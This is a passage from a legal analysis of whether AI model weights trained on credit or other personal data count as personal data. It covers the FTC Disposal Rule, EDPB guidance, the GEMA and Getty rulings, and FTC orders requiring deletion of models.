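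### Weights as aggregate information under the Disposal Rule

A lender's lawyer could make a similar argument under the Disposal Rule, although no court or regulator has adopted it. The argument is that the rule covers information derived from a consumer report only if it is also a record about an individual. That is why the rule does not cover a state's average credit score.

The lawyer would then say that weights are closer to the average than to the reports. The comparison is convincing for a credit-scoring formula with twenty coefficients fitted to 100,000 files. A language model has billions of weights, but each also combines adjustments from many people's data. Brännvall and colleagues report that even the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, describe AI models as aggregated data. The guidelines also warn that someone may still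 be able to infer things about an individual by prompting a model, so this description does not settle the matter in Europe.

The rule's purpose also lends the lawyer some support, because Congress wanted to reduce identity theft and a checkpoint is harder for a thief to exploit than a credit report. The FTC's standard for destruction allows some theoretical risk, since it requires only that nobody can practicably recover the information.

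*Getty* would be of limited use to the lawyer because it does not bind American courts and the English statute has no counterpart to the words "derived from", which the FTC reads broadly. Those words make it harder to argue that a product made from consumer reports is no longer connected to them.

The argument's main weakness is that the Disposal Rule's exclusion covers information that does not identify individuals, and mentions aggregate information only as an example. If a model can output an applicant's name together with her account number, its weights identify her even if they are called "aggregate." The argument is therefore strong for a twenty-coefficient formula and reasonable for a language model trained on varied text with duplicates removed. It is weakest for a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand credit files, which is roughly what a lender with a small private dataset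 might build.

### What a firm would do on this view

A lender that accepted this view would focus its privacy work on the datasets. It would secure the original files, the fine-tuning examples, the evaluation set and the logs, and erase each properly when it no longer needed them. If a former customer asked it to delete her data, it would delete her records and leave the model unchanged.

Once the system is running, the lender would filter the model's output, for example by blocking anything that looks like an account number. The Hamburg authority tells organisations that run a model themselves to use the developer's safeguards against extraction and add their own. It tells those that rent access to choose a provider with such safeguards and to settle who is responsible for what before they start.

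The lender would protect the weights as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Secrecy also helps protect privacy, because filters usually sit outside the weights and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without them. Stability released several versions of Stable Diffusion for download, and the judge in *Getty* accepted that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded them many times, perhaps millions of times. Users of the company's hosted service, by contrast, never received the model. A firm that publishes its weights can no longer rely on its filters to argue that personal data is hard to extract.

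A firm that guards its weights in this way will also wipe them from a server before selling the server, as it would if the Disposal Rule applied. The view matters in practice mainly when the firm wants to keep using, share or sell a model after deleting the data.

### When training text comes back word for word

The main objection to this view is that people have recovered training text, including personal details, from language models, which would be hard to explain if nothing in the weights corresponded to that text. Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that models, especially fine-tuned ones, sometimes reproduce training data, but doubts that this makes the stored model personal data.

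People who hold this view also argue that a match may be a coincidence. A model that generates millions of plausible phone numbers will produce some real ones, and nobody can tell which came from training without comparing them with the original data, which developers rarely publish. They are right that not every true answer is a leak. But the lender can make the comparison, at least until it deletes its training data, and a thief can check a phone number without that data by calling it.

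Hamburg also argues that extraction attacks may not make a person identifiable in law. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if someone could identify her by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction attacks may fail both tests, Hamburg says, because they take expertise and because deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of their 2023 attack at about $200, but Hamburg says this covered 25 million queries and not the researchers' time and skill, or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. However, attacks that only specialists could carry out in 2024 may become easier. The argument about lawful means also helps little under the Disposal Rule, which exists to prevent unauthorised access and has no exception for information that only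 a criminal would recover.

Defenders of the view can also argue that the prompt supplies part of the information. Someone who has to paste in the first half of an email to get the second half already has much of what they are looking for. This argument applies to some demonstrations but not all. In the test on Enron emails described earlier, the prompts were email headers with blank fields, and the model supplied the addresses.

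The last reply is that an occasional true output does not make the whole file a record. A few hundred recoverable addresses are a tiny part of what billions of weights encode, and it would be odd to call the entire model a record of those people. But a file can contain a record without being one as a whole. A lender discarding a disk that holds a million holiday photographs and one credit report still has to protect the report. The lender can erase that report and keep the photographs, but it may have no reliable way to remove one person's details from a model, so a duty that concerns a few people could end up governing the whole file.

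## The view that a model is personal data when data can be got out of it

On a second view, a trained model's legal status depends on what people can get out of it. If someone can obtain a customer's phone number from the weights with reasonable effort, the weights are personal data, and data protection law covers them as it covers the lender's files. If nobody can obtain anything about anyone in the training data, the model is anonymous and the law does not apply. Two models of identical design can therefore differ in status, and a model's status can change when researchers find a better attack.

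### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. National regulators had no common position. On 17 December, the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that not every such model can be considered anonymous, so regulators have to judge each one on its facts. The opinion is guidance for those regulators, not legislation.

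The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data from its training set. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate her voice, and a model designed to answer questions about named people from its training data. The EDPB reasons that other models may also have personal data "absorbed" in their weights. This data may no longer look like the original, but someone may still be able to extract it, and information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

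The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person whose data went into the training, that somebody will extract their personal data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Each likelihood must be "insignificant", a term the EDPB takes from the Court of Justice and doesn't define numerically. Because the test applies to every person, a model trained on the data of a million borrowers fails if an attacker can readily extract the data of one.

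Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of the model. The relevant factors include how unusual the training records are, who can reach the model, what else an attacker might know, and how much time and money an attack takes. Regulators should also consider accidents, such as a leak of the weights, and direct access to the weights, where filters on the model's answers give no protection.

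A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. It can point to careful selection of sources, removal of personal data before training, differential privacy, and tests in which people tried to extract training data or infer whose data was used. The EDPB cautions that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer's measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the model leaks no personal data.

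### EDPS v SRB and the holder's point of view

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

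The Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not automatically personal for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had a duty to inform people, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this relative approach to anonymisation in general. An organisation must ask for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous, then consider what each of those parties could realistically do. The details may change because the guidelines are a consultation draft, dated 7 July 2026, with comments closing on 30 October.

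The relative approach has limits that matter for weights. A company that processes data on a client's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the client's point of view, so a cloud provider cannot call a lender's weights anonymous just because its own staff don't know whose data went into them. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the holder too.

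The draft also weakens one of Hamburg's arguments, that extraction may not count because it may be illegal. The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, but says this assumption can be rebutted by evidence such as poor enforcement, earlier breaches in comparable situations and inadequate protection of the data. Its list of people who might try to identify someone includes rogue employees and cybercriminals. A contract that forbids users to extract data counts for less than a legal prohibition, and can only supplement technical measures.

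### The three criteria

The draft guidelines test anonymity with three criteria, which update those in a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor.

**No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no combination of attributes that belongs to only one person. A table of borrowers fails if only one of them was born in 1961, lives in a certain postcode and owes 183,400 euros.

**No Linkage** means that nobody can connect the data to other data about the same person. A table without names may fail this test if somebody can match its dates of birth and postcodes to a customer list.

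**No Inference** requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, depend on the data under test, and go beyond what general knowledge or data about the wider population would reveal.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis, because it may still be impossible to distinguish anyone and treat them differently.

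Weights usually contain no rows to isolate or match, so No Inference is the criterion that matters most for them. The EDPB explicitly applies it to AI models, which it describes as aggregating data into correlations. A model fails the criterion if someone can prompt it with what they already know about a person and get a specific and meaningful new fact about her.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has revealed something about a person or merely predicted it well. One way to find out is to compare a lender's model with the one the same training procedure would have produced from the same data without one customer's records. If a conclusion about her follows equally well from both models, it does not depend on her data.

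Suppose that A(D), given her name, produces the last seven digits of her phone number one time in three. A(D′) was not trained on the number, so it would produce the right digits by chance about one time in ten million. The difference can only come from her records. Now suppose both models estimate a 12% chance that someone with her income and debts will pay late. A lender may refuse her a loan because of that prediction, but it would have made the same prediction without training on her file, so the prediction does not make the weights her personal data. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a bank learns from old loans which combinations of attributes predict default and uses those patterns to assess a new applicant.

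The comparison is easy for a formula with twenty coefficients, which a computer can refit in seconds. Retraining a large language model once for each person in the data is impractical. Training also involves random choices, so a fair comparison would need several models trained with the person's records and several trained without them. The EDPB offers two alternatives: tracing how somebody reached the conclusion, or showing that they could have reached it from general knowledge.

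Whether an attack violates No Inference also depends on its accuracy. In another of the draft's examples, an attacker infers salaries for a large organisation's whole staff, but this is not a violation because only one is right and the attacker cannot tell which. An attack that identifies even one person with enough confidence is a violation, however many others it misses.

The draft is also relevant to the earlier problem of a file that holds details of only a few people. When a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and nobody handles them separately, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as containing personal data. A lender cannot separate the weights that encode one customer's phone number from the rest, so on this reasoning the entire file would fall under the GDPR.

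### The same weights held in three ways

Suppose the lender hires a team to attack its fine-tuned model. The team extracts no personal data through the ordinary query interface, but with a copy of the weights it recovers the account numbers of forty customers in three days.

The lender first keeps the weights in a controlled environment, on a machine that five engineers can use but cannot copy files from. The EDPB accepts in its 2024 opinion that a regulator might reach a different conclusion about an internal model than about a public one, and might require less testing. The draft guidelines add that, where security is appropriate, only authorised users are reasonably likely to have access. But the five engineers are authorised users, and they could easily carry out a three-day attack. The weights are therefore personal data for the lender, though the security controls make a leak less likely.

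Next, the lender offers the model as a query service. Clients never receive the weights, and the test results suggest that they cannot extract personal data from the answers. The lender still holds the weights, so the status of the weights has not changed. But it now has to consider many more possible attackers and test the interface more thoroughly, because one team's failure to extract data is limited evidence about what thousands of users might manage.

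Finally, the lender publishes the weights for download. Anyone who downloads them can now repeat the three-day attack or hire somebody who can. The lender has in effect disclosed forty account numbers to an unknown number of people, and it would need a legal basis for doing so.

In this example the weights are personal data throughout, but in a closer case the answer could depend on who has access to them. If the attack required equipment and expertise that the lender and its engineers could not realistically obtain, and a leak were very unlikely, the lender could argue that the weights were anonymous while they stayed on the isolated machine. That argument would fail if the model were published, since some of the people downloading it might well have the necessary equipment and expertise.

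### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one holder merely because someone else could identify the person it describes. This would have written a version of the relative approach into the GDPR, and opponents feared it would go further than the Court had.

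The governments of the member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (for example, replacing names with codes). The EDPB and the EDPS had opposed the Commission's wording. At that point, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text, so the existing definition remains in force. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's approach in June, arguing that it would give more interpretive power to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

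Another part of the Commission's proposal assumes that weights can contain personal data. It would let developers process sensitive data, such as health records, when building AI, provided that they tried to avoid collecting it. A developer that found sensitive data in its datasets or model would have to remove it, according to the proposed text reproduced by CED (2026), which represents European dentists. Out-Law News quotes the Commission's explanation that removing "memorised" data might require re-engineering the model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the data from affecting outputs or reaching other people. The Council's position has its own safeguards for sensitive data in AI training, so the final wording may differ. The rule would not cover ordinary credit data, which is not in the sensitive category.

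### The scholarly case

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards made an early version of the argument in 2018. They pointed to attacks that reconstruct training data or reveal whose records a developer used, and compared a vulnerable model to pseudonymised data. The GDPR treats such data as personal if somebody can use additional information to connect it to individuals, even though it looks anonymous.

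A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann made a similar argument about copyright in 2024, that a model which has memorised a work contains a copy of it. They compared training to compression, noting that a ZIP file also looks nothing like the document inside it. The comparison is imperfect because a ZIP file returns the whole document, while a model returns only some of its training data. But it still answers Hamburg's point that no key can recover the complete training data, because the law protects a single phone number as well as a complete dataset.

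Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply directly to Hamburg and the Danish regulator. They argue that the format of information is irrelevant, since a JPEG of a face can be personal data. They add that users can sometimes type a name into a model and get that person's details back, which they cannot do with a statistical report. Inaccurate information about a person is still personal data, so it doesn't help a developer that models often get details wrong.

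Nolte and colleagues also edited the weights of GPT-J-6B so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit left an unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower unchanged, but a reworded question about the president still produced "Trump". They take this as evidence that the model stores personal data that people can alter.

The experiment is less persuasive than their other arguments. The training data must have mentioned the president's name many times, so the result shows little about a customer whose phone number appeared twice. They chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone. Their argument applies only to data that the model has retained, which someone has to establish for each model, though they say it applies to any personal data.

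Scholars also disagree about data that a model has memorised but nobody has extracted. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes one view that memorising is itself processing and needs a legal basis, and another that it is a risk that has not yet materialised. The paper takes a middle position, that memorisation needs legal justification and that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach or spreads outside its original setting. The EDPB's test fits this position fairly well, because it applies before any leak and depends on how likely one is.

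A common objection is that developers could not carry out the duties, because they cannot find, correct or delete one person's data among billions of weights. Nolte and colleagues reply that a law still applies when it is hard to comply with. That seems right as a matter of law, but it leaves developers with obligations that they may have no reliable technical way to meet, which helps to explain why some regulators preferred Hamburg's position.

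### GEMA v OpenAI and California's AB 1008

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich accepted in a copyright case that weights can contain a text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple requests to ChatGPT had produced the lyrics largely intact. The court found the output too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence.

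The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The models held the lyrics as probabilities spread over many parameters, but the court still considered them fixed because people could perceive them with technical help. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users had simply asked for the lyrics.

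*GEMA* and *Getty* conflict less than their results suggest. Both sides in *Getty* accepted that the weights did not store the photographs, whereas the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. The reasoning in *GEMA* supports treating a memorised phone number as part of the model, though a famous song is likely to appear in training data far more often than a customer's number. The judgment was open to appeal when given. It interprets copyright law, so it does not bind anyone deciding what counts as personal data.

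California has put a version of this view into statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in many formats, including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Unlike the EDPB, the legislature did not say how likely or easy the output has to be.

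The amendment is narrow because the Act excludes most publicly available information. Being able to output a senator's date of birth, for example, probably wouldn't be enough to bring a model under the Act. The Act also largely exempts uses of consumer reports that the FCRA regulates, and personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute. Most of a lender's credit files would therefore be exempt, but customer messages that a retailer used to train a model might not be.

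### The same reading of the Disposal Rule

A lawyer could read the Disposal Rule the same way, although no court or regulator has. Fine-tuning on credit files manipulates the information in them, so the resulting weights fit the FTC's broad reading of "derived from".

The lawyer would still have to show that the weights are a record about an individual and identify someone. On this reading, the weights meet both conditions whenever somebody can practicably recover a named applicant's details from them. The rule's examples of proper destruction support this reading, because they require that nobody can practicably read or reconstruct the information. Weights from which somebody can reconstruct part of a credit report pose the same danger to the person it describes as a badly shredded report that somebody can piece together.

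One objection is that this view would make every credit-scoring formula consumer information, because lenders fit such formulas to credit reports. Banks would have to treat a formula's coefficients like credit files, which the FTC is very unlikely to have intended when it excluded aggregate information.

The objection fails because the information must also identify someone, as well as being derived from a report, and a typical scoring formula doesn't. The EDPB's comparison with and without one person's data shows why. If 100,000 borrowers have an average score of 700, removing one whose score was 500 raises the average by 0.002 points. Coefficients fitted to that many files usually change similarly little, and nobody can recover an account number from them. The formula is therefore not consumer information, but the score a lender gets by applying it to a new applicant's credit report is,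 because that score is derived from her report and is about her.

Some scoring models would still be personal data under this view, however. A k-nearest-neighbours model contains its training records, and a formula with hundreds of coefficients fitted to a few dozen borrowers may reveal some of the records it was fitted to. A language model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand credit files might or might not be personal data, depending on what an attacker can recover from it.

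This reading would be narrower than the European test in one respect. Under the GDPR, a model may fail that test because somebody can tell that a person's record was in the training data. In the lender's case, that reveals that the person was a customer or an applicant, but not what their credit report said. It is doubtful whether this alone would make the weights consumer information.

### What a firm would have to do

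If this view is right, a lender whose model fails the test must treat the weights like its customer files. Under the GDPR, it needs a legal basis to store, run or share the model. Nolte and colleagues note that uploading a model to a public platform also counts as processing. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

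The lender has to secure the weights in proportion to the risk. If a thief copies them, the lender may have suffered a personal data breach, and would normally have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator. The lender also has to set a retention period, because the GDPR does not allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than it needs. Old checkpoints may contain details that the final model does not, so the lender should erase them once it no longer needs them.

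Customers would gain rights over the model as well as the files. Nolte and colleagues suggest that when a customer asks to see her data, the lender query the model with structured prompts or invite her to propose her own. The lender would have to explain that it cannot extract everything and that some answers may be invented.

A request for erasure is harder to meet. Retraining the model without her data may be too expensive, and removing her data from the trained model may not work reliably. Nolte and colleagues suggest that some providers could filter her details out of the model's answers instead. A filter might satisfy a customer who only wants the chatbot to stop repeating her phone number, but the number would still be in the weights. If the training itself was unlawful, a regulator could order the lender to erase the model.

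The duties would also apply to firms that deploy models built by others. Hamburg would hold only the developer responsible for unlawful training, but if the model retains personal data, the EDPB expects the deploying firm to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. Both firms could avoid these duties if the developer could show that the model was anonymous, because the GDPR would then not apply to the weights.

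The Disposal Rule would require much less of an American lender. It would apply when the lender discarded the weights or transferred a disk that held them, but it would not stop the lender from indefinitely keeping a model that leaks credit data.

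## The view that a model should be destroyed with the data it was built on

Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB disagree about what a model's weights contain. The third view is that a company that had no right to collect or keep certain data should not keep a model it built with that data, regardless of what the weights contain.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued as an FTC commissioner that companies should not profit from data they collect illegally or from any algorithm they develop with it, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Suppose a lender promises unsuccessful applicants that it will delete their files, but keeps them and uses them to fit a scoring formula with twenty coefficients. The formula reveals nothing about any applicant, so it would probably pass the EDPB's test for anonymity. But it helps the lender predict defaults better than a competitor that kept its promises,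 and the lender would still have that advantage after deleting the files.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, gives practical reasons for deleting the model as well as the data. A company usually takes data in order to use it, so deleting only the data may leave the company with most of its gain. A fine could remove the gain, but regulators struggle to put a price on a privacy violation, and the company can keep using the model after paying. The model may also continue to harm people by inferring private things about them, such as their health or sexual orientation, including some people who may never have been in the training data.

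### A remedy for a violation

A model deletion order is a regulator's order to destroy models built on wrongly obtained or retained data. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the court order that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. Unlike the Disposal Rule's everyday duty, a deletion order applies to a particular company after an alleged violation and requires it to destroy things it would rather keep.

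Under this view, a lender that obtained credit reports lawfully and used them for a permitted purpose can therefore keep its model. If the lender later leaves the reports in a dumpster, it breaks the Disposal Rule, but that violation did not contribute to the model. The lender could not keep the model if it had obtained the reports without a permitted purpose and then trained on them, because the model would be a product of the violation.

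No federal statute or regulation specifically provides for model deletion in privacy cases. Slaughter based the FTC's authority to order it on the agency's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek injunctions in court, does not let it recover a wrongdoer's past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because it prevents future use of a model and involves no money. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed his article in Jotwell in September 2025, suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the monetary remedies they had lost. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion, because the FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases.

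### The FTC's orders, 2019 to 2025

| Company and date of order | What the FTC alleged | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | It falsely told Facebook users that it did not collect information identifying them | Any work product, including algorithms and equations, that came even partly from the data |
| Everalbum, May 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition, and kept photos after people closed their accounts | Models and algorithms it had developed even partly with the data |
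| WW International, for its Kurbo app, March 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data in breach of children's privacy law | The same as for Everalbum |
| Edmodo, June 2023 | Its education service collected pupils' data in breach of the same law | The same as for Everalbum |
| Ring, owned by Amazon, June 2023 | It unlawfully reviewed customers' video recordings | Models and algorithms it had developed even partly by reviewing and annotating the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
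| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Its biased face recognition system misidentified customers as criminals | Data, models and algorithms derived even partly from customers' photos and videos |

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that used Facebook data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The FTC generally gave it ten days to destroy the data and anything "that originated, in whole or in part, from" it. The company also had ten days to name, under oath, everyone it had shared the data with. The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in 'deceptive practices' with Facebook data mining* notes that the company had closed in 2018 after filing for bankruptcy, so the order may have achieved little. In July 2019, however, the FTC had accepted settlements with Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix that also required them to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

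In the Everalbum order, the FTC replaced the reference to work product with a defined term, "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part using" the data. Everalbum had combined its users' photos with publicly available datasets, but the words "in part" meant that the order still covered its models. A separate clause required the company to delete face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of a face that software uses for matching. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted the order with earlier votes that let violators keep their algorithms. In 2019, he had dissented from a settlement over children's data on YouTube, partly because the fine left Google with a better prediction algorithm.

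The exception in the Ring order is harder to interpret. Deleting a file is almost always feasible, so the exception may matter mainly where a company has built a model into products it no longer controls.

The Rite Aid case extended the remedy from unlawfully obtained data to harmful tools. The law professor Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an article still awaiting publication in August 2026, that the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. The first removes the profit from unlawfully obtained data. The second resembles a product recall, because it takes a harmful tool out of use even if the developer obtained all its data lawfully. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss how the case widened the remedy in the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Only the first remedy follows from the view that a company should lose what it built with data it had no right to.

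The FTC continued to use similar wording in orders against Avast and X-Mode in 2024 and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. The X-Mode order covered "derived data" as well as models and algorithms.

But the FTC did not always require companies to delete models when it could have. In 2023, it alleged that Amazon had trained speech recognition on children's Alexa voice recordings and had misled parents about deleting them. Amazon agreed not to create or improve models with recordings it should already have deleted, but the order did not require it to destroy its existing models.

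### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, the head of Clarifai, which develops facial recognition, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, without a formal agreement or any limit on what Clarifai could do with the data. OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit the transfer, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid and its parent group spent years concealing and denying it.

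The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. The companies paid nothing because the FTC cannot impose fines for this type of violation, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. The order bars the two dating companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. Clarifai may have acted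 under pressure from the FTC or on its own initiative.

Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Even a complete deletion would have come late, since Clarifai had held the photos for more than eleven years. The company did not say how long it had used the models. If deletion is meant to take away the benefit of improperly shared data, Clarifai may already have gained much of that benefit.

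On the day of the settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the OkCupid case as the first privacy action under the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chair, and notes that its obligations are lighter than those in many earlier orders. These signs suggest that the FTC will use deletion less, though its legal powers have not changed.

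### What European regulators may order

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a national regulator may fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed data. If erasing only that data is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the order is proportionate. In judging this, the regulator can consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, notes that the GDPR's erasure rules predate their use against models and leave open questions about feasibility and proportionality.

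The European approach still depends partly on what the weights contain. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, so the unlawful training should not affect that operation. A regulator could therefore fine the lender in the earlier example for keeping the applicants' files, but would find it harder to stop the lender using its anonymous formula. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, the lender would have to destroy the formula too.

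### When the tainted data is a tiny share

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in some cases but criticises the FTC's wording as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the whole model, however little the data contributed and however careful the developer was. He calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Under the FTC's wording, a single unlawfully used 500-word blog post would be enough to require deleting such a model.

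In ordinary disgorgement, by contrast, a court takes only the profit it can attribute to the wrong, and the claimant has to offer evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Wilf-Townsend also worries about private lawsuits. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models under copyright law, which permits but does not require such orders. If any claimant could threaten a company's main asset over a small amount of data, companies might have to pay settlements out of proportion to the harm.

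Supporters of the remedy reply that its severity is useful, because large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may need to exceed the harm, since regulators don't catch every offender, but he argues that this cannot justify an unlimited penalty. A better defence of the FTC is that it has mostly ordered the deletion of specialised models that depended heavily on the data in question. Wilf-Townsend grants that the orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were arguably proportionate.

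He proposes that courts first estimate roughly how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, a court should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model would do if it survived, how much its loss would hurt others, and whether a milder order would be enough. Milder orders include filters on the model's answers and unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. He compares the problem to a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay if the intrusion was small and innocent and removal would be expensive, but they are much less forgiving of an owner who knowingly built over the boundary.

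Kaminski objects that estimating the data's contribution would bring back the valuation problems that model deletion was supposed to avoid. That criticism is fair when the contribution is moderate, but a court would hardly need a calculation when it is very small or very large. One novel contributes little to GPT-4, while a face recognition model built mainly from users' photos gets most of its value from them.

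A lender's fine-tuned model is one of the middle cases. Suppose the lender downloads a general language model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 credit files it had no right to use. The files are a tiny fraction of the text that shaped the weights, but they are why the fine-tuned version is more useful to the lender than the original. Destroying that version would not be very harsh, because the lender could download the original again and fine-tune it on lawful data.

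The loss depends largely on the cost of retraining. If only 50 of the 5,000 files were unlawful, the lender could remove them and repeat the fine-tuning, perhaps in a few hours. For a company that trained a large model from scratch, the same "no bad bytes" rule could be ruinous. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A deadline that allowed time for retraining would reduce the disruption, but the company would still pay for the training twice.

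### Copies, derived models and other people's products

An order to destroy a model would be fully effective only if the lender also found the checkpoints, backups and small test models described earlier, because it developed each of them at least partly with the data. Without a record of which data went into which model, it might miss some, or have to destroy models that never used the data because it could not prove that they hadn't. A firm that takes this view seriously would keep such a record from the start and avoid mixing data of doubtful origin into a model it could not do without.

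Distillation makes tracing harder. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so the new model can acquire much of the old one's skill without seeing the original data. The Cambridge Analytica wording might cover the new model, because the model originated indirectly from the data. It is less clear whether the Everalbum wording would, because the developer used the answers and not the photos. No court has decided the question. Wilf-Townsend notes that a company allowed to keep a model can use it to help train later ones, so an order that did not cover distilled models would leave an obvious way to keep the benefit of the data.

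Other companies may also hold copies of the model. If a developer has published its weights, an order to delete them binds the developer but generally not the people who downloaded them. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama, of which others hold millions of copies. It is unclear how this should affect a court's decision. Deletion may do the victims little good, but refusing to order it would reward the developer for distributing the model widely.

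Rite Aid had to tell third parties that had received its customers' photos to delete the photos and the models they had trained on them. This order reaches further than one against a single company, although it still relies on the third parties to comply. It also raises Lee's main practical objection, described in Kaminski's review, that deletion often has little effect on the wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the supply chain, and can hurt innocent businesses that built products on the model. For example, a data broker that sold unlawfully collected records to a developer could keep its payment while the developer's customers lost a tool they relied on. Lee accepts that deletion may still be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks it often will not be. A recall could start with a warning or a repair, which would do less damage to the developer's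 customers.

### Who checks that the model is gone

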